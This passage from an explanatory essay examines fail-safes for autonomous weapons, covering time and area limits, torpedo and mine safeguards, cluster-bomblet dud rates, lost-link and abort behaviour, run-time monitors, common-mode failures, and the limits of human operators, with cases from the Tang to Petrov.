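Even if testers miss a rare error, engineers can design a weapon so that the error does less harm. One such countermeasure is a fail-safe, which makes the weapon harmless when something goes wrong. Every fail-safe has a trigger, such as a set time passing or radio contact being lost, and it can't stop an error that doesn't set off that trigger. UNIDIR warns that no technology is entirely fail-safe. But torpedoes, mines and cluster munitions have carried fail-safes for decades, and their record gives some idea of which kinds work.

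### Limits on time, area and number of attacks

A time limit relies on a clock that starts at launch. When the time runs out, the weapon flies home, lands or disarms itself. To stay within an area, a weapon keeps comparing its position with a stored boundary, and turns back or disarms itself when it reaches the line. Its makers can limit the number of attacks with a counter in the software, or by giving it only one bomb.

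Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar transmitters. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so a crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. If both had a fault that made them mistake a civilian transmitter for an enemy radar, the Harpy would be much more likely to come across one. Either weapon could hit only one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

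Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip 200 metres wide, so it searches 20 square kilometres an hour. Each square kilometre contains two civilian vehicles, and the drone mistakes 1% of them for tanks.

Vehicles seen in an hour: 20 × 2 = 40

Chance of at least one mistake: 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

With a 15-minute limit, the drone would see ten vehicles, and the chance of at least one wrong attack would fall to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Arming the drone with only one bomb wouldn't change either percentage, but it would prevent a second wrong attack.

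None of these limits distinguishes a right target from a wrong one, so they don't prevent a first error inside them. An area limit also depends on navigation. If a drone's satellite receiver places it two kilometres too far south, the drone will fly two kilometres past the commander's northern boundary before turning back. Clocks are more dependable. The Patriot's clock at Dhahran drifted by a third of a second in 100 hours, which would hardly affect a drone's 15-minute limit.

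Physical limits are the hardest for a software error to override. A drone with one bomb can't drop two, however badly its software fails, and a drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes can't search for an hour. But a drone with a short battery life may find nothing before it has to stop, so the army needs more drones to do the same job. A shared fault can still cause 200 wrong attacks if the army launches 200 drones at once instead of a few at a time.

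### Torpedoes that turned back

On 24 October 1944, the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged Japanese transport in the Formosa Strait. The crew had checked the last two torpedoes for about an hour and seen that the steering mechanism moved freely. According to the Navy's damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the torpedo curved sharply to the left as soon as it came out of the tube, ran in a tight circle and hit the submarine near the stern about 20 seconds later. Nine men survived. The weapon had worked well until then, with 22 of the 24 torpedoes fired on that patrol hitting enemy ships, according to the Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)*.

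The torpedo did have a fail-safe. As it moved forward, the water turned a small impeller, which armed the warhead after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. This protected the submarine from an explosion just outside the tube. But by the time the torpedo came back, it had run about 330 yards and was armed. On these figures, an arming distance of 400 yards would have saved the Tang, and the torpedo would still have worked against the transport, which was about 900 yards away. A torpedo running in a wider circle would have armed before it returned even at that setting, so designers also needed a device that reacted to the turn.

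The Navy was developing an anti-circular-run device when it wrote the report. Such a device typically measures how far the torpedo has turned from its intended course and, if it has turned too far, stops the engine or keeps the warhead from exploding. The device can't detect faults that don't involve a large turn, and if it takes its heading from the same gyroscope that steers the torpedo, a faulty gyroscope can make both the steering and the device fail. The Tang was probably not the only submarine lost this way. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* also attributes the sinking of the Tullibee in March 1944 to a circular run, and adds that the Navy never completely solved the same problem in an older model, the Mark 14.

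Homing torpedoes are closer to modern autonomous weapons. The American Mark 24, which aircraft dropped against submarines from 1943, steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers and couldn't tell a German propeller from a British one. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* reports that if the torpedo rose above a depth of about 40 feet, a pressure sensor overrode the homing system and sent it back down, away from surface ships. A version that submarines fired at enemy escorts had a maximum depth instead, so that it wouldn't dive towards the submarine that had launched it.

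The designers added other precautions over time. The Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* describes homing systems that stay inactive until the torpedo has run a set distance. According to NavWeaps, a later torpedo, the Mark 35, had an anti-circular-run feature and upper and lower depth limits on its search. During the war, Allied aircraft also had orders not to drop homing torpedoes while working with friendly ships, but one torpedo still chased the British carrier HMS Biter.

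The depth ceiling meant the Mark 24 couldn't attack a German submarine on the surface. But the torpedo didn't have to recognise anything, because ships and submerged submarines are at different depths, which a simple sensor can measure. A drone looking for tanks has no equally simple way to avoid hitting farmers on tractors, since tanks and tractors use the same roads.

### Mines and spent torpedoes under treaty

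Hague Convention VIII of 1907 requires fail-safes in some naval weapons. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. It also forbids anchored mines that stay live after breaking loose, and torpedoes that stay live after missing. In each case, the weapon is no longer where its users meant it to be and could hit anyone's ship.

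An anchored mine can meet this standard with a simple mechanism. The pull of the anchor cable keeps the firing mechanism ready, and if the cable breaks, a spring makes it safe, so the mine doesn't need a separate device to detect the break and respond. An autonomous weapon could use the same principle by requiring a steady signal to fire, so that a broken wire or a crashed computer would leave it unable to attack.

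The treaty itself was weak. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of it, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, partly because it binds the warring states only if all of them have joined. The study also finds that the convention doesn't cover modern mines, which can react to a ship's magnetism or sound without contact. But the study concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

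A 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires two fail-safes in anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. The first is self-destruction, in which the mine blows itself up after a set time. At most 10% of mines may fail to do so within 30 days. The second is self-deactivation, in which the mine permanently loses something it needs to work, such as battery power. With both fail-safes, at most one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

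Out of 10,000 mines, then, as many as 1,000 may be left after 30 days, but no more than ten may still work after 120. If the first device only just meets its limit, the second has to disable 990 of the remaining 1,000 mines, so it can fail in at most 1% of them. A battery should be able to meet that limit because it goes flat without needing a signal. The mine becomes harmless because a part has stopped working, much as the anchored mine does when its cable breaks.

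Neither fail-safe helps someone who steps on the mine on the third day. A deactivated mine also contains explosive, and someone who finds it can't easily tell that it won't go off. A drone that destroys itself at the end of an unsuccessful flight doesn't leave a live warhead in a field, but the self-destruct device doesn't stop the drone from attacking a wrong target it finds earlier.

### Claimed and observed failures of the M85

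The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that artillery shells scatter by the dozen. Human Rights Watch distinguishes at least two versions, an older one and a newer one with a self-destruct device for bomblets that don't explode on landing. According to Ynetnews, the maker claims that fewer than 1% end up as duds. Norwegian test firings in 2006 came close to that figure, with a failure rate slightly above 1%.

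In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined how the bomblet performed in combat, mainly in southern Lebanon, where Israel used it in 2006. They concluded that the failure rate was likely around 10%, according to a summary by Norwegian People's Aid, the aid organisation that published the study. That is about ten times the maker's figure.

Norwegian People's Aid also clears mines and campaigned for a ban on cluster munitions, so it had an interest in a high figure. But one of the authors was chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which advises Norway's armed forces. Combat failure rates are also difficult to measure, because researchers have to estimate how many bomblets landed in an area as well as find the duds. In a presentation of the study published by Norwegian People's Aid, the authors accept that the true rate might be higher or lower than their estimate,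 but find very little support for a rate as low as 1%.

Several things could explain the gap. In combat, bomblets land on soft soil, in trees and among rubble, while testers tend to use firm, open ground. The bomblets used in Lebanon were also six or seven years older than those in the Norwegian tests. Another possible reason is that the self-destruct device and the main fuse both depend on the bomblet arming itself as it falls. If something interrupts the arming, both may fail.

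A reported failure rate can also be low because it leaves out some failures. Norwegian People's Aid gives an example in which 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail to explode, a failure rate of 7%. If 35 of those are armed, a manufacturer can report a "dangerous dud rate" of 0.7% by not counting the other 315. The unarmed duds are probably less sensitive, but they still contain explosive and someone still has to clear them. Anyone buying a drone with a fail-safe should ask what the maker counts as a failure, and whether anyone has measured the failure rate outside a test range.

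The number of duds depends on how many weapons are fired as well as on the failure rate. British forces fired about 100,000 M85s at Basra in 2003. A 1% failure rate would have left about 1,000 duds there, and a 10% rate about 10,000. Norwegian People's Aid calculates that even a 1% failure rate across all the cluster munitions used in southern Lebanon in 2006 would have left about 40,000 duds.

When governments negotiated a ban on cluster munitions in 2008, some wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct devices. According to Norwegian People's Aid, the study informed the talks, and the final treaty doesn't exempt a bomblet merely because it has such a device. In *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved*, the organisation still holds that no newer bomblet has disproved the findings.

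### What a weapon does when its data link fails

Most drones exchange signals with a control station many times a minute. If the signals stop for longer than a set time, the drone switches to stored instructions. It may climb and circle to regain contact, fly home along a planned route, land, or destroy itself.

For an armed drone, the instructions also have to cover the use of force. Scharre distinguishes three options. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that people have already authorised, and doesn't use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" drone can also shoot back in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" drone keeps finding and attacking new targets without human approval. This third option makes a supervised weapon fully autonomous just when nobody can correct it, though armed forces may want that option where they expect constant jamming.

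These instructions do not address any error that occurs while the link is working. A drone can mistake a bus for a missile launcher while in perfect radio contact. The instructions are also software, so they can contain programming errors.

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test flight from a base in Maryland. The aircraft should have followed its instructions for lost contact and returned, but it flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital before operators regained control and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software fault.

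A fault in the lost-link instructions can stay hidden through any number of ordinary flights, because the drone doesn't use them until the link fails. Testers therefore have to cut the link on purpose, at different points in the mission. They would need 300 cuts without a failure to claim with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the instructions fail less than 1% of the time.

### Recall, abort and shooting the weapon down

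For a recall or abort command to work, someone has to notice the error, decide to stop the attack and send the command. The weapon then has to receive it, check that it's genuine and break off.

In April 1999, an American crew launched a guided weapon at what they believed was a Serbian radar. A crew member steered it using pictures from a camera in its nose. Scharre recounts that the picture became clearer about 12 seconds before impact and showed the outline of a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member steered the weapon into an empty field. He could do this because he had a live picture, a working link and somewhere safe to send the weapon.

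Without any one of those, an abort command may be useless. It also can't help in the last moments of an attack. If a drone dives at 100 metres a second, and it takes two seconds for the picture to arrive, the operator to decide and the command to reach the drone, nobody can stop it in the final 200 metres.

A command to stop a weapon may have to be carried out by the same computer that has gone wrong. Engineers who launch test missiles often avoid this by fitting a separate radio receiver with its own battery, which can stop the engine or destroy the missile even if the guidance computer has failed. The solution is simpler for ship-defence guns, because their controls run through cables and the crew can reach the gun and disconnect it.

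If the weapon doesn't respond at all, its owners may have to destroy it. On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. An F-15E fighter destroyed the drone's engine with a missile as it headed for the border with Tajikistan. The operators then regained contact and steered it into a mountain. American commanders also considered sending fighters during the Fire Scout incident. They had to weigh letting the helicopter run out of fuel against shooting it down where the wreckage might hit someone.

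Shooting a weapon down doesn't require any part of the weapon to work, so it can succeed when every fail-safe on board has failed. But someone has to know where the weapon is and have another weapon close enough to hit it. The Reaper was a single, fairly slow aircraft in airspace that American fighters controlled. An army couldn't easily shoot down 200 small drones over a front line before they had used their bombs.

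### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a simple, separate program that checks what the main program is about to do against fixed limits and overrides it if the action would break them. The fail-safes described above react instead to a clock, a position, a lost signal or a person.

Suppose a drone's main program orders the release of a bomb. The monitor first checks that the drone is inside its permitted area, that no friendly unit has reported a position nearby, that the drone has not used up its permitted attacks, and that the main program has labeled the object the same way in, say, 20 pictures in a row. If any check fails, the monitor blocks the release and makes the drone circle or go home. Under the US directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon that cannot keep within its limits should likewise stop or seek an operator's input.

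The monitor's main advantage is its small size. Nobody can fully check a large neural network in the main program, but the monitor may need only a few hundred lines of code, which engineers can test thoroughly or even prove correct. They also don't have to repeat this work when someone retrains the network, as long as the limits stay the same.

C-RAM, a gun system that American air bases have used to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, tracks friendly aircraft and automatically creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each one. Scharre notes that a person also had to approve each target. A related system on F-16 fighters calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot doesn't react, rolls it upright and pulls it up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system's designers considered it more important to avoid interfering with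 the pilot than to prevent crashes, because pilots would switch off a system that kept taking control.

Flying into the ground is an easy error to define, but attacking the wrong vehicle is much harder because the monitor would need to recognise vehicles itself. If a drone labels a delivery van as a tank in 20 pictures in a row, inside its area and far from friendly troops, the attack passes every check in the example. Engineers could add a rule that rejects anything less than six metres long, which would exclude many vans but not a bus or a large truck. Monitors therefore work best for limits that engineers can express as a measurement.

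### Why two safeguards can fail together

Adding safeguards can sharply reduce a weapon's calculated error rate. If the main program chooses a wrong target once in 1,000 attacks and a monitor misses one such error in 100, both fail in 0.001 × 0.01 of attacks, or one in 100,000. This calculation is correct only if the two failures are independent. A common-mode failure, in which a single cause affects both the program and the monitor, can make them fail together much more often.

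A backup computer offers little protection against a software error if it runs the same program as the main one. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two navigation computers on its first flight in 1996, one as a backup for the other. Both ran the same program, and both shut down when a number became too large for the space programmers had given it. The rocket veered off course, broke up and destroyed itself less than a minute after launch.

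A natural remedy is to have different people write each program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment they published in 1986. Students at two American universities worked independently from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence system. Each version had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together in about 130 cases. They failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed at once.

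The programmers hadn't copied each other. Different people made mistakes in the same places because some cases, such as unusual arrangements of the radar points, were more difficult. The experiment used students and a small program, so the exact numbers wouldn't apply to a modern weapon. But there's no obvious reason why professional programmers would find every case equally easy.

Writing several versions can still reduce failures. Suppose a weapon used three of the experiment's 27 versions and followed the majority. Based on the published counts, a random set of three would fail about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, the set would fail more than 600 times less often. An engineer who assumed independence and multiplied the individual failure rates would therefore overestimate the benefit by a factor of more than 30.

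Common causes of failure can also come from outside the software. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had backup generators and seawalls. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's power and set off a tsunami that went over the walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators. UNIDIR adds that complex systems contain many shared connections of this kind, and cites the two lost space shuttles and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster as failures that extra safeguards did not prevent.

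Two image models in an autonomous weapon are likely to share blind spots if they were trained on the same pictures, even if different companies wrote the code. If a monitor uses the same camera as the main program, mud on the lens will block the view of both. Safeguards that work differently help more, such as a radar that measures the object's size, a clock, or an empty bomb rack. The Mark 24 torpedo's pressure sensor was a good safeguard partly because a fault in the homing system couldn't affect it.

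### How many sound missions should a monitor stop?

A monitor can also stop a weapon that is working properly. Suppose an army flies 10,000 drone missions, and the main program malfunctions in ten of them. If the monitor catches 90% of malfunctions but also trips in 2% of sound missions, it will stop about nine malfunctioning missions and about 200 sound ones.

Malfunctions stopped: 10 × 0.9 = 9

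Sound missions aborted: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Sound missions aborted for each malfunction stopped: 200 ÷ 9 ≈ 22

Even with a false-alarm rate of only 2%, the monitor is right in just nine of about 209 aborted missions, or 4%, because sound missions far outnumber real problems, as with the friendly flights over Iraq in 2003. The monitor is worth having if one malfunction does more harm than 22 aborted missions. If a malfunction could destroy a bus full of people, and an aborted mission means that a drone comes home with its bomb, the army should probably keep the monitor. But if the weapon defends a ship against missiles, 22 wrongful shutdowns could lead to the loss of several ships. Switching off that kind of weapon leaves people undefended, as the soldiers at Dhahran were when their Patriots didn't fire.

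Suppose the enemy starts jamming the drones' navigation, making their position readings erratic. The monitor can no longer determine whether the drones are inside their area, so it trips in half of all error-free missions.

| | Normal conditions | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| False trips in sound missions | 2% | 50% |
| Malfunctions stopped, out of 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Sound missions aborted | About 200 | 4,995 |
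| Sound missions aborted per malfunction stopped | 22 | 555 |

The monitor catches as many malfunctions as before, but the enemy has found an easy way to stop half of the army's attacks. Commanders would be tempted to switch the monitor off, and then all ten malfunctions would go ahead. They would probably be most tempted in heavy fighting, when the main program is also more likely to meet conditions that its developers didn't expect.

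Requiring two monitors to agree before they abort a mission can reduce false trips. If each has the error rates above and they err independently, together they would catch about eight malfunctions (10 × 0.9 × 0.9) instead of nine, and abort about four sound missions (9,990 × 0.02 × 0.02) instead of about 200. But if both get their position from the same jammed receiver, they will trip together, and the army will again lose nearly half its missions.

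Engineers can also make a false trip less disruptive. Instead of going home, the drone could hold its fire, keep flying and check its position again after a minute. This would save many missions when jamming comes and goes, though it would also give a malfunctioning drone more chances to pass the check.

### The off switch as a target

Like the monitor that can be jammed, anything that can stop a weapon gives the enemy something to attack. Hall (2017) warns in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that hackers might disable an autonomous weapon or, at worst, take control of it. An army that installs an off switch in every drone could lose its whole fleet in a minute if the enemy learned to use the switch. On this view, a drone that accepts no commands after launch is safer for the side that sends it.

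Iran may have shown how an enemy can exploit a fail-safe. In December 2011 it captured an American RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iranian forces had jammed the control link so that the drone would fly home automatically, then sent it false navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no one has independently confirmed the Iranian account. But the method is plausible, because a drone's response to a lost link is predictable.

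A weapon such as a drone can check who sent a command. Before launch, the drone and its control station store the same secret key. For every command, the station calculates a code from the key, the command and a serial number, and sends the code with the command. The drone repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match and the serial number is new. The serial number stops an enemy from resending a recorded command. If the code is 128 bits long, a random guess has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right.

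In practice an enemy would try to steal the key or find a coding fault in the program that checks it. If each drone had its own key, an enemy who captured one drone couldn't use its key to stop the others. Engineers can also design the drone's radio to accept a command to stop but none to attack, so that a forged command can waste a mission but can't turn the drone against its own side.

Authentication doesn't help against jamming, because a jammer only has to drown out the real command. A cable avoids the problem, and both armies in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic line behind them. But the line limits how far the drone can go, and it can snag or break.

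Scharre also doubts that cutting the link would keep hackers out. Malicious software can get into a weapon during maintenance, for instance on a memory stick. Cutting the link removes one way in, but if the enemy finds another, the owners can't regain control. He therefore thinks armed forces will usually be better off with more opportunities for human control.

The other reply is to use limits that work without a communications link, so that an enemy has no command to forge or block. These limits have weaknesses too, but most are harder to exploit.

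| Fail-safe | Does it need a link? | What an enemy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on time or ammunition | No | Wait until the weapon has to stop |
| Limit on area | No, but it needs accurate navigation | Send false position signals |
| Instructions for a lost link | No, they start when the link fails | Jam the link to start them |
| Abort command | Yes | Jam the command, or steal the key and forge it |
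| Run-time monitor | No | Create conditions that trip it |

The objection is therefore strongest against abort commands and weakest against simple limits on time and ammunition. It shows why an off switch isn't enough on its own, but it's a poor reason to leave out the other fail-safes. If an army expects heavy jamming and wants its drones to keep attacking without a link, it needs those simple limits most, because nobody will be able to call the drones back.

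## Can a human operator catch the error in time?

A person can notice things that limits on a weapon's operating time and area don't account for, such as children climbing out of a truck that the software has labelled a missile launcher. Many proposals for autonomous weapons therefore rely on human control, meaning a person's ability to understand, direct, limit and stop a weapon's use of force.

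An operator needs five things to act as a safeguard: information that doesn't depend on the machine's assessment, enough time, training, the authority to refuse or stop an attack, and a working link to the weapon. The American crew member who steered a guided weapon away from a Serbian church in 1999 had all five.

### Seeing something the machine hasn't interpreted

Suppose software marks a tank on a map with a red symbol, and an officer must decide whether to approve an attack. If the officer sees only the symbol, they can check that it lies inside the permitted area, but they can't tell whether the object is a tank. Video would help, unless the officer sees the same blurred footage that the software used. A report from a soldier nearby would help more, because the soldier is unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason.

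In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of the operator's role in air defence, examines this case alongside the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. According to Iran's investigators, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning its radar, so the airliner seemed to come from a different direction. The operator couldn't reach his superiors and fired without permission. If their account is right, the operator looked at the radar display before firing, but the display was wrong. A call to the airport could have exposed the mistake. The misalignment was a human error, but a coding fault that rotated the radar picture would have looked the same on the screen.

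### The seconds available

Suppose a ship's radar first detects an incoming missile at 25 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 25,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 83 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in 28. If the software takes five seconds to work out the missile's path and the ship's interceptor takes ten seconds to reach it, the crew has 15 seconds less than that to decide. Keeping time for a second interceptor in case the first misses takes away another ten.

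| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until impact | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Left for a decision, with one shot | 68 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Left for a decision, with a second shot in reserve | 58 seconds | 3 seconds |

A trained person can do something useful in 58 seconds, such as calling a nearby ship or checking a list of friendly flights. If four fast missiles arrive together, the 13 seconds leave about three for each, which is only enough time to press a button or not.

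Lists of ground targets put a different kind of pressure on people. If one officer at a time had to review 1,000 proposed targets in 24 hours, roughly the pace Central Command claimed in Iran, each target would get about 86 seconds. That may be enough to recognize a bus in a picture, but it's too short to catch the kind of mistake officials described at Minab, in which a building had become a school since someone entered it in a database.

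This limit is partly a choice, unlike a missile's speed. Reviewing each of the 1,000 targets for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, which 21 officers could cover in one eight-hour shift. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a finding that about 20 people using the Maven software performed comparably to an American targeting cell of 2003 that needed more than 2,000. An army that saved so many staff could reassign about 1% of them as reviewers. The reviews would slow it down somewhat, and ten minutes may be too long for a moving target, but that problem rarely applies to buildings.

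### What Hawley learned from Patriot crews

Even a minute is of little use to an operator who has stopped paying attention. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes his more than 35 years of work on the Patriot as an engineering psychologist. After the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

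Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably catch the error in time. People are very poor at watching a machine for hours while nothing unusual happens. When something does happen, they first have to work out what the machine has been doing and why, which takes longer than if they had been running it themselves. A long period without mistakes makes the problem worse, because operators begin to skip checks.

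The Patriot's design made errors harder to catch. Engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a wrong shot mattered little compared with a missed warhead. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are also airliners and friendly jets. Its automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence a decision, so in practice they either let the system run or stopped it. After the first shootdown, commanders tried to add a second check by keeping the launchers on standby, but a Patriot still shot down the F/A-18.

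The Army had also cut training and used less experienced crews after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed that a more automatic weapon needs less skill. Hawley thinks it needs more skill, because an operator must understand how the software produces its results in order to recognise a wrong one. In his view, a supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. But courses hardly grew longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one, and similar mistakes recurred in tests whenever events did not go as expected.

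This is one insider's account and gives no error rates. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he had some reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. However, the Army's own board of inquiry also criticised training based on "rote drills", and crews made the mistakes in later tests after being told about the danger.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force allowed Patriots to fire only with its specific approval. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is incoming. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after that. The board also recommended a reprimand for the officer who hadn't stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the officer had done what the Army trained him to do.

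### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator may act on wrong advice, or may overlook a danger because the machine gave no alarm. People can also distrust a machine too much, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the example of the Vincennes crew, who disregarded correct information from the ship's Aegis system.

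Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment with a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and taught them to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures of partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI program and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

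People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers, so if the advice was right about half the time, it should have contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds. On that assumption, people changed their answer in about 46% of the disagreements (0.23 ÷ 0.5).

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they gain more.

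The 23% counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so it isn't a rate of automation bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice. The results for people who did badly in practice are more telling. Depending on how much they knew about AI, between about 50% and almost 70% of the relevant changes they made after AI advice corrected a mistake, and the rest introduced one.

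In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets were less prone to bias, and their trust more closely matched the quality of the advice. The researchers had thought the cadets might do worse, because officers are under pressure to decide fast. They suspect that military training and lessons about AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

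The result is encouraging but limited. Only 45% of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit, and those who volunteered may have been more careful than the rest. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so the experiment doesn't test the loss of attention that worries Hawley, the kind that comes from watching an empty radar screen all night.

Better software can also make operators worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one program proposes a wrong target one time in ten, and its operator, who sees mistakes every day, catches 80% of them. Of 1,000 proposals, 100 are wrong and 20 get through. A better program is wrong one time in 100, but its operator has come to trust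 it and catches only 20% of its mistakes. Of 1,000 proposals, ten are wrong and eight get through. The better program is still safer, but it reduces wrong attacks by a factor of 2.5, not the factor of ten you would expect from its test results.

### Measuring how much a person contributes

An operator who approves every proposal has no effect on what the weapon does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure an operator's effect. Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An action with even odds has an entropy of one bit, and an action that is certain has none. The human share is the uncertainty that remains about the final action when one already knows what the machine did, divided by the uncertainty when one doesn't:

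Human share = H(action, given the machine's output) ÷ H(action)

Suppose a program recommends attacking half of the objects it sees and sparing the other half, and the operator reverses 5% of its recommendations in each group. To someone who doesn't know the recommendation, an attack and no attack are equally likely, so the entropy is one bit. Someone who does know it can predict the result 95% of the time, and the remaining entropy is

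−(0.05 × log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 × log₂ 0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

The operator's share is therefore 0.29 ÷ 1, or 29%.

| Recommendations the operator reverses | Human share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 50% | 100% |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure, which captures how much influence an operator has but not how well they use it. An operator who reverses half of the recommendations scores 100%, even though they may be choosing at random. An operator who carefully checks every recommendation of an excellent program and agrees with nearly all of them scores close to zero.

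Douer and Meyer find that the human share of responsibility is often low even when a person has important functions to perform, and conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can mislead. Their model assumes that the abilities of the person and the machine are known and constant, and it leaves out time pressure. An army could still treat it as a warning if its operators almost never overrule the software, because either the software is very good or nobody is checking it. Supervisors could find out which by inserting known mistakes into exercises and counting how many the operators catch.

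### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published claims by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a decision-support system the army used in Gaza. According to the officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and a check of a sample had found it wrong in about 10% of cases. They said that early in the war people often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

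The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Citing later press reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They interpret the results as reflecting the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

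The army hasn't published records that would show which account is correct. The officers had direct knowledge, but they were anonymous and may have described the practice of only some units. The army has an obvious interest in having its own version believed, and a rule that analysts must check a target doesn't show how long they spent checking.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake, though the army didn't necessarily attack all of them. A 20-second check of the target's sex would catch a woman on the list but not a man whom the software had confused with somebody else, which is the error a reviewer most needed to find. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the more important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose how sure the system had to be. A lower threshold puts more militants on the list but also more people who aren't militants,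 so reviewers have more errors to catch.

### Petrov's decision

Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. The Soviet Union was already on alert. Three weeks earlier its forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and it feared retaliation.

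The officer on duty was Stanislav Petrov. Oko soon reported four more launches, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that an American attack would begin with far more than five missiles. He also knew that Oko was new and had faults, and ground radars showed no missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the alarm.

Petrov had most of what an operator needs to catch an error in time. Ground radars gave him information independent of Oko, and he had several minutes to decide. He was an engineer who knew the system well, and his job was to judge the warning before passing it on. He later said he had been far from certain, and thought colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack.

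Petrov's decision shows that a person can use common sense that nobody had programmed to catch an error that a machine reports with high confidence. It gives almost no information about how often people do so. If operators caught only one such error in 20, the first try would still have a 5% chance of success, so by the convention that weapon testers use, a single success rules out only rates below 5%. People also remember Petrov because he was right. In a counterexample from the same month, people decided to fire on the Korean airliner. Petrov was also not the last safeguard, because Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch if he had passed on the warning.

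### How jamming removes the operator

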